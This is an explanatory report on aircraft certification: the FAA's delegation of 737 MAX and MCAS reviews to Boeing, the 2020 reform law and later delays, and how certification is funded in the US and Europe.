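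The FAA banned the MAX from flying in the United States on 13 March 2019. NBC Bay Area reported that the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once per event. A panel from the Air Force, NASA, the FAA and a government transport laboratory examined the changes, and none of its members had worked on the original certification.

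### What the FAA kept and what its engineers knew

The FAA itself decided which rules applied to the MAX, which exceptions to allow and what training pilots would need. It also issued the certificate. Boeing's ODA, its in-house unit of FAA delegates, therefore did not cause the weaknesses in the certification basis.

At the start of the project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans to Boeing's ODA, which was therefore approving the methods of proof as well as the results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that delegating plans did not seem to be common at the FAA. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent, including the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

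The FAA at first kept some safety documents for its own review, including those for MCAS. Kitroeff and colleagues report that FAA managers delegated review of the MCAS documents to Boeing in 2016, in a batch of safety assessments they believed to be low risk. The FAA said the decision reflected the consensus of the team. Boeing was expanding MCAS at the time.

The two FAA engineers responsible for MCAS knew of it from an early Boeing review, which described software that would activate only in rare, sharp turns at high speed. They never received another safety assessment, and FAA rules did not require Boeing to send one. The documents the FAA did receive were mostly revisions of those for the earlier 737 NG, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. Boeing provided only a summary of its hazard assessment, around the time of the official flight tests, when it was too late for the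 FAA to influence the design.

Claims Journal (2020) reported that the department's inspector general had accused Boeing, in an earlier document, of withholding key information about MCAS. But Boeing had described the enlarged system to an FAA test pilot in several briefings in 2016. The pilot's job was to evaluate how the aircraft flew, not whether the system was safe. Courthouse News also reported, from the same inspector general's document, that FAA flight-test staff had learned of the changes but the engineers responsible for certification had not.

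The FAA group that decides on pilot training was also too poorly informed about MCAS to judge what pilots needed to learn about it. One of Boeing's design objectives was that NG pilots should need no simulator training to fly the MAX. Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed because it believed the system was insignificant.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers searched their files and found no complete analysis of MCAS. They learned the details when Boeing executives came to the agency's Seattle office a few days later. One FAA employee interrupted to ask why Boeing had not updated the safety analysis.

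### Pressure on Boeing's delegates

Several members of Boeing's ODA said that managers made it difficult for them to judge the company's work as the FAA would.

In one case Boeing removed a senior engineer who was acting for the FAA, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019). Former delegates told the newspaper that their position had weakened because Boeing, rather than the FAA, now appointed them, and because they now rarely dealt with the agency directly. Meanwhile, FAA managers were pressing their own engineers to delegate more and to approve Boeing's safety assessments quickly.

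The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on ODA members working on the MAX. The FAA's Boeing office had interviewed members, and the interviews led to a formal finding and a corrective action. Boeing's procedures made it hard to raise a concern outside the company. A member with a problem had to try to solve it within the ODA first. Members could contact the FAA to clarify a technical point, but then had to summarize the conversation for the ODA.

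The FAA later proposed penalties over similar conduct at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA alleged that Boeing put undue pressure on ODA members there or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019, and that employees in two units reported to managers who held no approved ODA position. In the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2021), Boeing and the FAA agreed that any such interference undermines FAA oversight.

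This is good evidence about working conditions at Boeing, but it does not show that anyone pressured the people who approved the MCAS analysis. They may instead have shared their colleagues' assumptions, which would be harder to fix with rules against interference.

### Where the 96 per cent comes from

The often repeated claim that Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work comes from one sentence in the investigation by Kitroeff and colleagues, which attributes the figure to a single unnamed FAA official. The figure described the position "by 2018", a year after the MAX got its certificate, and the article does not explain what the official was counting. In Gizmodo's version, the FAA let Boeing "self-certify" 96 per cent of its work.

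POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* quotes the inspector general as reporting in 2015 that one manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Two months after the New York Times article, the FAA's deputy head gave Congress a figure of 94 per cent. *FAA Aviation Certification* (Elwell, 2019) divided certification into four stages: fixing the rules, planning, analysis and testing, and the final decision. The 94 per cent applied only to analysis and testing, and the FAA did not delegate the other three stages.

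Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that delegation is generally measured by certification plans and the documents due under each plan. So the 96 per cent is most likely the share of these items that Boeing's delegates could approve on the FAA's behalf. Like the auditors' figure of more than 90 per cent, it counts routine and critical items equally. People still cite the 96 per cent figure partly because it fits a common complaint about companies "grading their own homework", which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, now apply to AI developers.

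Elwell's version is also misleading, but it understates the risk of the delegated work. He told Congress that this work "involves lower risk and routine items". By then the FAA knew it had delegated the safety documents for MCAS.

### Why the review failed

The MAX's certification failure is usually blamed on delegation, and two official reviews support that explanation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not give its staff enough independence.

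The FAA has delegated more than 90 per cent of the certification work on large aircraft for several decades, according to Aviation Week. Roberts recalls in *The FAA delegating safety assessments to Boeing is not new* that the agency drew intense criticism in the mid-1990s for letting Boeing control much of the certification of the 777. Because the practice is so old, it cannot by itself explain why the 737 MAX went wrong. The review team also wrote that the extent of delegation is not a danger in itself, provided the FAA stays engaged.

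FAA engineers examined another part of the MAX themselves, but it made little difference. They worried that fragments from an engine breaking apart could cut the rudder cables, and they suggested a second set of cables or a computerised control, but Boeing resisted. In July 2015 the head of the FAA's Seattle operation sided with the company, Kitroeff and colleagues report, although FAA managers conceded that the design "does not meet" the agency's guidelines on protecting flight controls. An internal FAA panel later criticised the managers, but by then they had let Boeing approve the cables. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the agency's attitude regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to favour the interests of the company it regulated. If that is right, having the FAA make more of the findings itself would not have been enough.

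Incomplete information better explains the MCAS case. According to the review team, if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. Boeing deserves much of the blame, since it knew what it had changed. The FAA deserves some too, because its rules let an applicant quadruple a system's power without submitting a new safety assessment.

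The FAA was also short of people who could have asked the right questions. The 24 engineers in its Boeing office supervised an ODA of about 1,500 people and also made the agency's own findings on five families of aircraft. Two engineers with 50 years' combined experience left in the middle of the project. The FAA replaced them with one who knew little about flight controls and another who had finished a master's degree three years earlier. It also had very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines.

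FAA staff spent 110,000 hours on the MAX, roughly ten people working full time for five years. A lack of expertise in the right areas seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of hours. In March 2019 the FAA told Congress that doing without ODAs would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion (AIN, 2019). A few more specialists in flight controls and pilot behaviour would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

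The changed product rule helps explain why nobody studied MCAS and its sensor together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had presented each change separately, and that the process did not assess how the changes worked together in the whole aircraft. Applying for a new certificate might not have been enough to solve the problem, since the 787 was an entirely new design and its batteries still failed.

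A direct FAA review might not have caught the mistake about pilots, because Boeing's assumption that they would respond within four seconds matched the official guidance. The European and Canadian authorities also reviewed how Boeing controlled the MAX's development, and they approved the aircraft. EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures as evidence, but Boeing kept it internal. For the angle-of-attack sensors, that analysis considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never analysed false readings from one sensor alone, which occurred in both accidents.

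Still, a determined reviewer could have found better evidence than the guidance. A Boeing test pilot had taken about 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and the House committee's report describes the result as "catastrophic".

These causes also made one another worse. The FAA decides how closely to review a system partly by how dangerous it is, and for MCAS it relied on Boeing's assessment of the danger. That assessment depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. FAA managers considered the system low risk and delegated its review, and after that the agency's engineers were badly placed to notice that the assessment no longer matched the software. The wrong assumption therefore made the design look safe and helped remove the review most likely to expose the error.

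When Boeing sought approval for the repaired MAX, the FAA did test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests as well.

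## Certification since the 2020 reform law

In December 2020, a month after the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Many of its provisions respond to specific mistakes in the MAX's certification. The applicant still produces the evidence, and the FAA still delegates much of the review. But the FAA must now know more before it delegates, and the people doing the delegated work have more protection.

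### What Congress changed

FAA engineers never received a safety assessment of the enlarged MCAS. An applicant for an airliner's type certificate must now give the FAA a safety assessment of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, along with the system's design details and the ways it can fail. The applicant must also disclose any poor handling quality that it relies on software to correct. MCAS fits both descriptions. The applicant must submit all of this to the FAA itself, even if a delegate is reviewing the system. It must also report any later design change that would materially alter these submissions.

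Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS among revisions of older documents. A company that wants to amend a certificate must now start with a single document that lists all the new and changed systems it knows of.

The applicant's judgement still matters, because part of the duty to disclose covers only failures that the applicant expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. But Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS however it classified the system, because MCAS acted without a command from the pilots. The fine for knowingly breaking the disclosure rules is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company selling airliners. The FAA's power to withhold the certificate is probably a stronger deterrent.

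The act also limits delegation for critical features, meaning those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA must validate the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings about such a feature or the review of its safety assessment. For MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption, although the agency's own guidance supported that figure. The FAA can also waive the limit for tasks it considers routine, and its managers had considered the MCAS documents low risk.

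Congress also tried to correct the assumption about pilots. According to *Division V*, a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, the act orders an expert review of the pilot reaction times that manufacturers and the FAA assume. Pilots with different levels of experience, from American and foreign airlines, must try out aircraft during certification. For each significant change to an existing airliner, the applicant must use realistic reaction times to assess how the change affects the whole aircraft, and the FAA must review the assessment.

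Other provisions protect the people who make the findings. The FAA must decide within 30 days on each new member that a manufacturer proposes for its ODA, and can withdraw its approval at any time. It also assigns advisers to give members a direct contact at the agency. A supervisor who harasses or threatens a member faces a civil penalty, and members must report any interference they see. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that companies may not give members work that conflicts with their certification duties. Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gained whistleblower protection similar to what airline employees already had.

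The act also addresses pressure inside the FAA. It ended bonuses for FAA staff who met manufacturers' certification schedules and created a formal appeal process for compliance disputes. FAA leaders and company executives may not discuss a dispute outside that process unless they disclose the conversation publicly. The appeal process might have helped the FAA engineers whose managers sided with Boeing over the MAX's rudder cables.

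Interference continued after the law banned it. AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported that in September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an ODA member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member evidently resisted and the FAA found out, but nobody knows how many similar cases it has missed.

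### Safety management systems and the 2024 panel

A *safety management system* is a set of formal, company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging their severity, reducing the risk and checking whether the measures worked. U.S. airlines already had to have one. Under the 2020 act, the FAA also had to require one from manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate.

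The system must let employees report concerns confidentially and without fear of punishment, and the company must send the FAA a summary of the reports at least twice a year. The system must also collect feedback from airlines and pilots to check that the assumptions made during certification are correct in service. The FAA approves the system and audits it regularly.

Certification examines a design at one moment, while a safety management system is supposed to keep the company looking for problems all the time. This is attractive for an authority that can't read every document, but the FAA can check the procedures more easily than it can check whether people believe in them. The act set a deadline of early 2023 for the final rule requiring these systems, but the FAA didn't issue it until April 2024.

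A panel of experts examined the voluntary system that Boeing had already set up. The act required the FAA to convene the panel within 30 days, but the agency took two years to name the members. The 24 seats went to NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, other companies with ODAs and independent experts. A finding needed the support of ten members, and a recommendation needed 18. The panel could enter Boeing's premises, interview employees and read unredacted records.

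The panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework, but many employees didn't understand their part in them. Some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. The panel also criticised Boeing for giving too little weight to pilots' views and to the study of how people use machines, which had been a central weakness of the MAX.

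Boeing had improved its ODA somewhat by reorganising management so that supervisors had fewer opportunities to interfere with ODA members. But managers could still retaliate against members through pay and layoff decisions. That risk will be hard to remove completely as long as the members work for the company.

Interviews are better evidence of what employees believe than of how often retaliation happens. But those beliefs matter a great deal to a reporting system, because employees who fear retaliation for reporting a hazard will probably keep quiet, even if that fear is mistaken.

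### An approved design with missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the expert panel reported, a *door plug* blew out of the side of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills the opening for an emergency exit that is not needed when an airline installs fewer seats. Nobody died, but the blowout left a door-sized hole beside the passengers.

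The design called for four bolts to stop the plug from sliding upwards out of its fittings. The NTSB found that the bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a supplier could repair some rivets, and had closed it without replacing the bolts. Boeing could not produce a record of the job, so no inspector knew to check it. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers adequately. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

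Better type certification would not have helped, because the approved drawings included the bolts. The 2020 act allows fines of up to $1 million for each aircraft that a manufacturer presents knowing that it does not match the approved design, but such fines have little effect on a company that has lost track of what its workers did.

Taking the final check away from Boeing did not help either. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*), so it issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft itself. An inspector at the end of the production line could hardly have noticed that the bolts were missing, because they belonged behind the cabin's wall panels.

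This makes the FAA's decision to return the right to Boeing look more reasonable. When it began to share the job with Boeing in alternating weeks, the FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch more of production. An inspector who is there when workers open a door plug is more likely to prevent this kind of accident than one who signs a form afterwards.

Boeing's delegates and government inspectors had comparable results when they alternated weeks, which suggests that the delegates were no more lenient. But this was limited evidence for returning full authority to the delegates in July 2026. Boeing knew its results were being compared, and the comparison could not reveal faults that neither group could see at the end of the production line.

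The FAA's stronger response to the accident was to limit production. It capped the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month, raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. The cap limited Boeing less than it might have, because investigations and a strike kept production well below it for much of 2024. Still, the FAA could make production increases depend on quality at a factory it had already approved, which a type certificate alone does not do.

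### Three late airliners

The three Boeing airliners awaiting approval when the act passed are the best test so far of how it works. The FAA approved the 737-7 (also called the MAX 7) on 3 August 2026 and the 737-10 (the MAX 10) on 20 October 2026. The 777-9, the first version of the larger 777X, had still not been approved in December 2026.

The 737-7, a shorter version of a model already in service, took more than eight years to get from its first flight, in March 2018, to its certificate. The 787, an entirely new design, had taken 20 months. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new legal requirements "significantly prolonged" the process. The head of Boeing's airliner business also mentions the pandemic and unspecified "challenges" in ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

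But Boeing's design caused some of the delay. The MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing asked the FAA for an exemption so that the 737-7 could enter service before a repair was ready, then withdrew the request a few weeks after the door-plug accident. In July 2025, Boeing said the redesign would push approval of both the 737-7 and the 737-10 into 2026. The FAA required the redesign, along with changes to the flight-control software and the cockpit alerts, before it approved the 737-7.

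Boeing was also late with its evidence. In October 2022 the FAA told the company that some of its safety documents for the 737-7 were incomplete. The incomplete material included information about how pilots would respond to catastrophic hazards, the same kind of analysis that had been wrong for MCAS.

The FAA cleared the 737-10 for certification flight tests in November 2023, when Boeing still expected approval in 2024, according to FLYING's *Boeing 737 Max 10 Clears Significant FAA Hurdle*. The aircraft needed nearly 1,000 test flights. In July 2026, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* reported that the flight tests were complete and the system safety assessments were 32 per cent complete. Boeing still had to finish the assessments and send its final documents to the FAA.

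The FAA approved the aircraft about three months later, so at that stage it was mostly waiting for Boeing. What the fast finish means for safety is less clear. FAA staff may have followed the assessments closely as Boeing wrote them, or they may have had to read a great deal in a short time.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes the 737-10 as the first commercial aircraft to meet the act's full requirements. However, the act had required new airliners approved after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. When Boeing was about to miss the date, Congress exempted the 737-7 and 737-10 in exchange for smaller improvements, including a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

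The deadlines for older aircraft ran from the 737-10's approval, so airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to modify the 737 MAXs they already fly. The FAA made Boeing correct MCAS before those aircraft returned to service, so the remaining risk is much smaller than it was. But each delay in approving the 737-10 also let airlines fly the older aircraft for longer without the improvements.

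The 777-9's delay is the hardest to assign to one cause. Boeing had planned to deliver the aircraft in 2020. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let certification flight tests begin, because Boeing had not supplied enough data and a test aircraft had pitched up or down without a command from its pilots. The FAA allowed the tests to start in July 2024. A month later, Boeing found broken parts in the structure that attaches the engines and stopped flying its test aircraft for several months.

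These were Boeing's problems, but the cause of later delays is less clear. In autumn 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery to 2027 and took a charge of $4.9 billion. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said there were no new technical problems and that certification was taking longer than the company had planned. The authority could have been slow or Boeing's plan could have been too optimistic, and Boeing had an obvious interest in blaming the authority.

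In September 2026 Ortberg warned that some tests could slip into 2027, according to *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). Another German report, *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, attributed the delays to the missing approval of GE Aerospace's engines. The FAA had certified the original engine in 2020, so the missing approval was presumably for a later modification. By November, Lufthansa expected its first 777-9 in the second quarter of 2027, ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* reported, while Emirates did not expect its first until the end of that year.

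### The complaint that certification is too slow

At an event in Washington on 30 September 2026, the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of his own department. "We need to make sure we have safe aviation, but can we move faster?" he asked. He worried that slow approvals would discourage manufacturers from developing new aircraft and let China get ahead (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*).

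Mark Burns, president of the business-jet maker Gulfstream, made the most specific complaint. In 2014, his company began a family of five jets with similar cockpits and flight controls. In AIN's *Gulfstream's Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026), he calls the process "very transactional" and says that certifying each of the first three felt like starting over. He wants the FAA to oversee the riskiest tests and leave the routine ones to manufacturers. Certification of the fourth jet, the G800, went better because the FAA collaborated more and concentrated on the high-risk issues.

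This is some of the better evidence that the authority itself causes delay, because making a company prove the same thing three times adds little to safety. But it is poor evidence against the 2020 act. The FAA certified the first two of those jets before the act, in 2018 and 2019, and the G800 well after it, in 2025. Long certification projects also predate the act, as the 787 shows.

Burns's remedy also depends on knowing in advance what is risky. In the original MAX, the FAA concentrated on what it considered high risk, which did not include MCAS. Similarities between related aircraft can hide an important difference, so somebody still has to check that a supposedly common part does the same job in the new jet.

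The FAA has proposed a less risky way to save time. In June 2026 it published a plan to write frequently used special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety into its ordinary rules for airliners. Engineers would no longer have to draft and negotiate the same special condition for one aircraft after another. The FAA expects this to lower costs without reducing safety, which is plausible because it already applies these requirements. The public comment period ended in September, and the agency has not set a date for a final rule.

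In September 2026, a House committee approved a bill on air taxis and similar aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*). The bill would make the FAA publish expected time ranges for steps such as issue papers and special conditions, and update its guidance on delegation. The ranges would not be binding, so the FAA could still take longer over a difficult design. A Senate committee had approved its own version in July.

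Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, broadly agrees with the critics. CAPA's *US FAA administrator* quotes him in May 2026 as wanting to work with industry early "so that we're not the bottleneck". Two months later he told Shepardson that the aim was to collaborate more with Boeing without softening the rules. Early contact is useful if it helps the FAA learn about a system like MCAS while the manufacturer can still change it, but dangerous if FAA staff come to treat the manufacturer's schedule as their own. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2020 because of that danger.

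The delays can't be divided precisely among their causes, because neither Boeing nor the FAA has published a record of how long each of them held each document. For the two 737s, Boeing's design faults and late documents explain a large part of the wait, and the new law explains some of it. These causes overlap, because if Congress requires a more thorough safety assessment and Boeing takes two years to write it, both have contributed to the delay. Some of that time went on analysis that Boeing should have done for the original MAX.

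## Who pays for aircraft certification

Certifying an airliner involves three costs. The applicant pays for its own tests and analysis, which for the 787 included building and flying six test aircraft. It also pays the employees who review that evidence on the authority's behalf. The third cost is the authority's own review, which is paid for by passengers through taxes in the United States and by the applicant through fees in Europe.

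People who worry that industry money makes regulators lenient usually mean money for the authority's review, which is almost certainly the smallest of the three costs. Even in the United States, the applicant pays the other two.

### Taxes on tickets and fuel

Most of the FAA's money comes from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, a federal account that receives the taxes on flying. Passengers pay 7.5 per cent on domestic tickets plus a flat charge for each flight, shippers pay 6.25 per cent on air freight, and aircraft operators pay a tax on fuel. Congress decides each year how much of the fund the FAA may spend.

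The FAA had $13.71 billion for its operations in the 2026 fiscal year. According to the *FY27 DOT House funding tables* (2026), $13.04 billion of that came from the trust fund and $0.67 billion from general revenue. General taxpayers therefore paid about 5 per cent, down from 10 per cent the year before.

Most of this money pays for air traffic control. The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* put the 2026 budget of its safety organisation at $1.80 billion, or 13 per cent of the operations budget. One of that organisation's eight offices certifies aircraft. The organisation also licenses pilots, inspects airlines and oversees the transport of dangerous goods, so certification costs much less than $1.80 billion.

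The FAA probably spends tens of millions of dollars on certifying a single airliner, based on a rough estimate from its budget. Its safety organisation has the equivalent of 7,482 full-time employees, at an average cost of about $240,000 each, including overheads. FAA experts spent 200,000 hours on the 787, or about 100 years of full-time work, which would cost roughly $24 million today at that average. The figure would be higher if specialist engineers cost more than the average employee.

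The FAA didn't charge Boeing for that work, because it doesn't charge American manufacturers for type certificates. The agency collected $175 million in user fees in 2025, including $161 million from aircraft that crossed American airspace without landing. Congress used the overflight money to subsidise flights to small communities. The only certification work on the FAA's list of fees is foreign, such as approving overseas repair stations that service American aircraft. Fees for that work brought in $11.3 million.

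The FAA doesn't charge companies for review, so a company that submits incomplete safety documents, as Boeing did for the 737-7, pays the agency nothing for the extra time its engineers spend on them. Passengers on Airbus planes also help pay for Boeing's certificates. But passengers benefit from the review too, so it isn't obviously unfair that they pay for it.

Several presidents have proposed paying for more of the FAA's work through fees. In 2007 the Bush administration asked Congress to replace most of the ticket taxes with charges based on the cost of the services, and Congress refused. The dispute was mainly about air traffic control; certification fees were a small part of it and never had many supporters. Private pilots and business-jet operators led the opposition, because they expected to pay more and found a fuel tax simpler. Airlines wanted those operators to pay a larger share.

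Congress has also repeatedly used annual spending laws to stop the FAA from introducing new user fees that no law specifically authorises. One likely reason is that an agency with its own income depends less on Congress. The accounting would not be an obstacle, since the appropriation text the FAA proposed for 2027 would let it keep money it received for issuing aircraft certificates.

### Delegation as payment in kind

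An American applicant pays no certification fee, but it contributes in kind by paying the salaries of the delegates who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Without them, the FAA would have to do the same work with public money or leave it undone.

In 2019 the FAA said it would need 10,000 employees and $1.8 billion to do without ODAs, which is the best available measure of how much companies contribute to the review of their own products. The sum is as much as the FAA now spends on its whole safety organisation, which employs fewer than 10,000 people. The FAA was defending delegation at the time, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. But even if the true cost were half as much, companies would be contributing far more than any certification fee is likely to raise.

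Taxes fund only part of the American system. They pay for the findings that FAA staff make and for their supervision of the delegates, while the applicant pays for the rest. The applicant's share does not appear in the federal budget, so the system looks more independent of industry money than it is.

### Europe's price list

EASA charges for its work according to a public price list. The current list is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347*, which replaced a 2019 regulation on 1 January 2026.

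For most aircraft, the applicant pays EASA a flat fee based on the aircraft's weight. The fee for an aeroplane of more than 150 tonnes is €2,885,540 a year for as long as the project lasts, and the fee for one of up to 1.2 tonnes is €7,440. For less predictable work, including the certification of air taxis that take off vertically, EASA charges €347 for each hour its staff spend. The applicant must normally pay in advance.

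The charges continue after approval. The holder of a type certificate for an airliner of more than 150 tonnes pays EASA €1,621,840 a year if the design is European and €505,820 if it is foreign. The lower rate makes sense because a foreign authority does most of the supervision of a foreign design. EASA also charges companies for approving and supervising their design organisations. A company with more than 7,000 design staff pays about €4 million a year for supervision.

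Fees provide most of EASA's income. EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) puts the agency's budget at €259.1 million, with €171.3 million from fees and charges and €45.2 million from the EU. Another €37.6 million appears under "budgetary corrections", which seems to be money from earlier years. Without that amount, fees and charges make up about 77 per cent of the year's expected income and the EU subsidy about 20 per cent.

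Fees make up an even larger share of the funding for certification alone. The regulation is meant to recover the full cost of EASA's services from their users, and EASA must keep the fees in a separate account. The EU subsidy mainly pays for other work, such as writing rules.

The price list changed because the old one no longer covered EASA's costs, even though prices had risen with inflation each year. The increases EASA lists add up to about 23 per cent between 2020 and 2025. A study group set up by EASA's board recommended that revenues cover all costs, according to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026* by ERA, an association of regional airlines. Flottau called the proposed increase "significant" in *EASA Proposes Higher Fees Starting In 2026*. EASA expects about 22 per cent more fee income in 2026 than it expected for 2025.

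The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also recovers most of its costs through charges on the companies and people it regulates. It took back responsibility for approving aircraft designs when Britain left the EASA system at the end of 2020. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets the CAA set its own charges after consulting the people who will pay them and the Secretary of State. In the EU, the Commission sets the charges, as EASA (2026) explains in its guidance for applicants. The CAA therefore has more control over its income than EASA does, but it has to consult companies whose work it reviews about what to charge them.

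### The bill for a large airliner

Suppose a European manufacturer developed an airliner the size of the 787 and took as long over it as Boeing did, eight years and 151 days. After the first year, EASA charges for each extra day at 1/365 of the annual fee. At 2026 prices, the application would cost:

8 × €2,885,540 + (151/365) × €2,885,540 ≈ €24.3 million

This is close to the roughly $24 million that the FAA's review of the 787 would cost today, but the two authorities would not necessarily do the same amount of work for the money. At €347 an hour, €24.3 million pays for about 70,000 hours, roughly a third of what the FAA's experts spent. EASA can manage with fewer hours partly because it accepts more of the company's own declarations. It also charges separately for supervising the design organisation. If the company had more than 7,000 design staff, this would add about €34 million over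 the same period, though that would cover its other projects too.

EASA's fees and charges are very small compared with the cost of developing the aircraft. The Seattle Times estimated in 2011 that the 787 programme had cost Boeing more than $32 billion by the first delivery, including the cost of building early aircraft. The type certificate fee would be less than 0.1 per cent of that, and adding the charges for the design organisation would bring the total to about 0.2 per cent. Even if only half of Boeing's spending went on development, EASA's bill would be less than 0.5 per cent of that half.

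Delays cost a manufacturer far more than certification fees. The $4.9 billion charge that Boeing took in 2025 over delays to the 777-9 is well over a thousand times EASA's annual fee for an aircraft of that size. Manufacturers therefore have a strong financial reason to want quick approval, whoever pays the authority's staff.

### Do fees buy leniency?

An authority might go easy on the companies that pay its salaries. The fees themselves would encourage this only if the authority lost money by being strict, which EASA's price list mostly prevents. If EASA rejects an application or stops work on it, the applicant still owes the fees up to that day. A manufacturer can appeal EASA's decision, at a cost of up to €100,000, but it can't take its application to a cheaper or friendlier authority within the EU.

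EASA earns more in the long run if it approves an aircraft, because the annual fee starts only when the company has a certificate. Over thirty years, the fee for a large European airliner would come to nearly €49 million, about twice the cost of the application in the example. But this is a weak incentive for any individual official, since nobody's salary depends on a single certificate. EASA also earns about €7,900 for each extra day a large project takes, so its fees reward slowness slightly more directly than leniency.

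Companies may have more influence over the total fees EASA charges than over any one certification decision. EASA must give its industry advisory body a breakdown of costs every year, and the regulation says that fees should not endanger the competitiveness of European industry. Manufacturers could use these rules to argue for a smaller authority, though the 2026 fee increase suggests that they don't always succeed.

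The American experience is the best reason to doubt that fees are the main problem. The FAA charged Boeing nothing to certify the 737 MAX, yet FAA managers sided with the company over the rudder cables and delegated the review of MCAS to it. The FAA's 2017 plan for its certification service said that the service "balances the business needs" of applicants with the public's expectations for safety. Congress, career prospects and years of working with the same engineers can all lead an agency to see applicants as customers, even when it charges them nothing.

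EASA, which unlike the FAA charges for certification, did its own review of the MAX and let it return to service two months after the FAA did. This doesn't prove that fees make an authority stricter, because EASA had also approved the original MAX, and by 2020 every authority had reason to be careful.

In a 2012 special report, the European Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four EU agencies it examined, including EASA, managed conflicts of interest adequately. EASA had no policy of its own on such conflicts at the time, but has since adopted one. The auditors looked at the interests of staff, board members and outside experts, not at fees, and they did not test whether EASA had approved anything it should have refused. Their finding is a reason to watch where an authority's people worked before and where they go next, however the authority is funded.

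The best measurements of how fees affect a regulator come from medicines. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply for approval of a new drug. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. It renegotiates those deadlines with the industry every five years. Reviews became much faster. If fees had made the FDA careless, more of the drugs it approved should have turned out to be dangerous.

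Berndt, Gottschalk, Philipson and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, compared drugs approved before and after the change and found no significant difference in the share that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But withdrawals are rare, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate increase in risk. It also can't separate the effect of the fees from the effects of other changes in the same years.

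Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the drug regulator's deadlines instead. They found that approvals piled up just before each deadline, and that drugs approved in those last weeks later had more withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts than others. Staff at the regulator had disputed some of the data behind an earlier version of this research. The researchers also could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, and harder cases may take longer to decide. But all these drugs came from companies under the same fee system, so the fee alone cannot explain why the late approvals had more safety problems. Pressure to finish by a fixed date is a more plausible cause.

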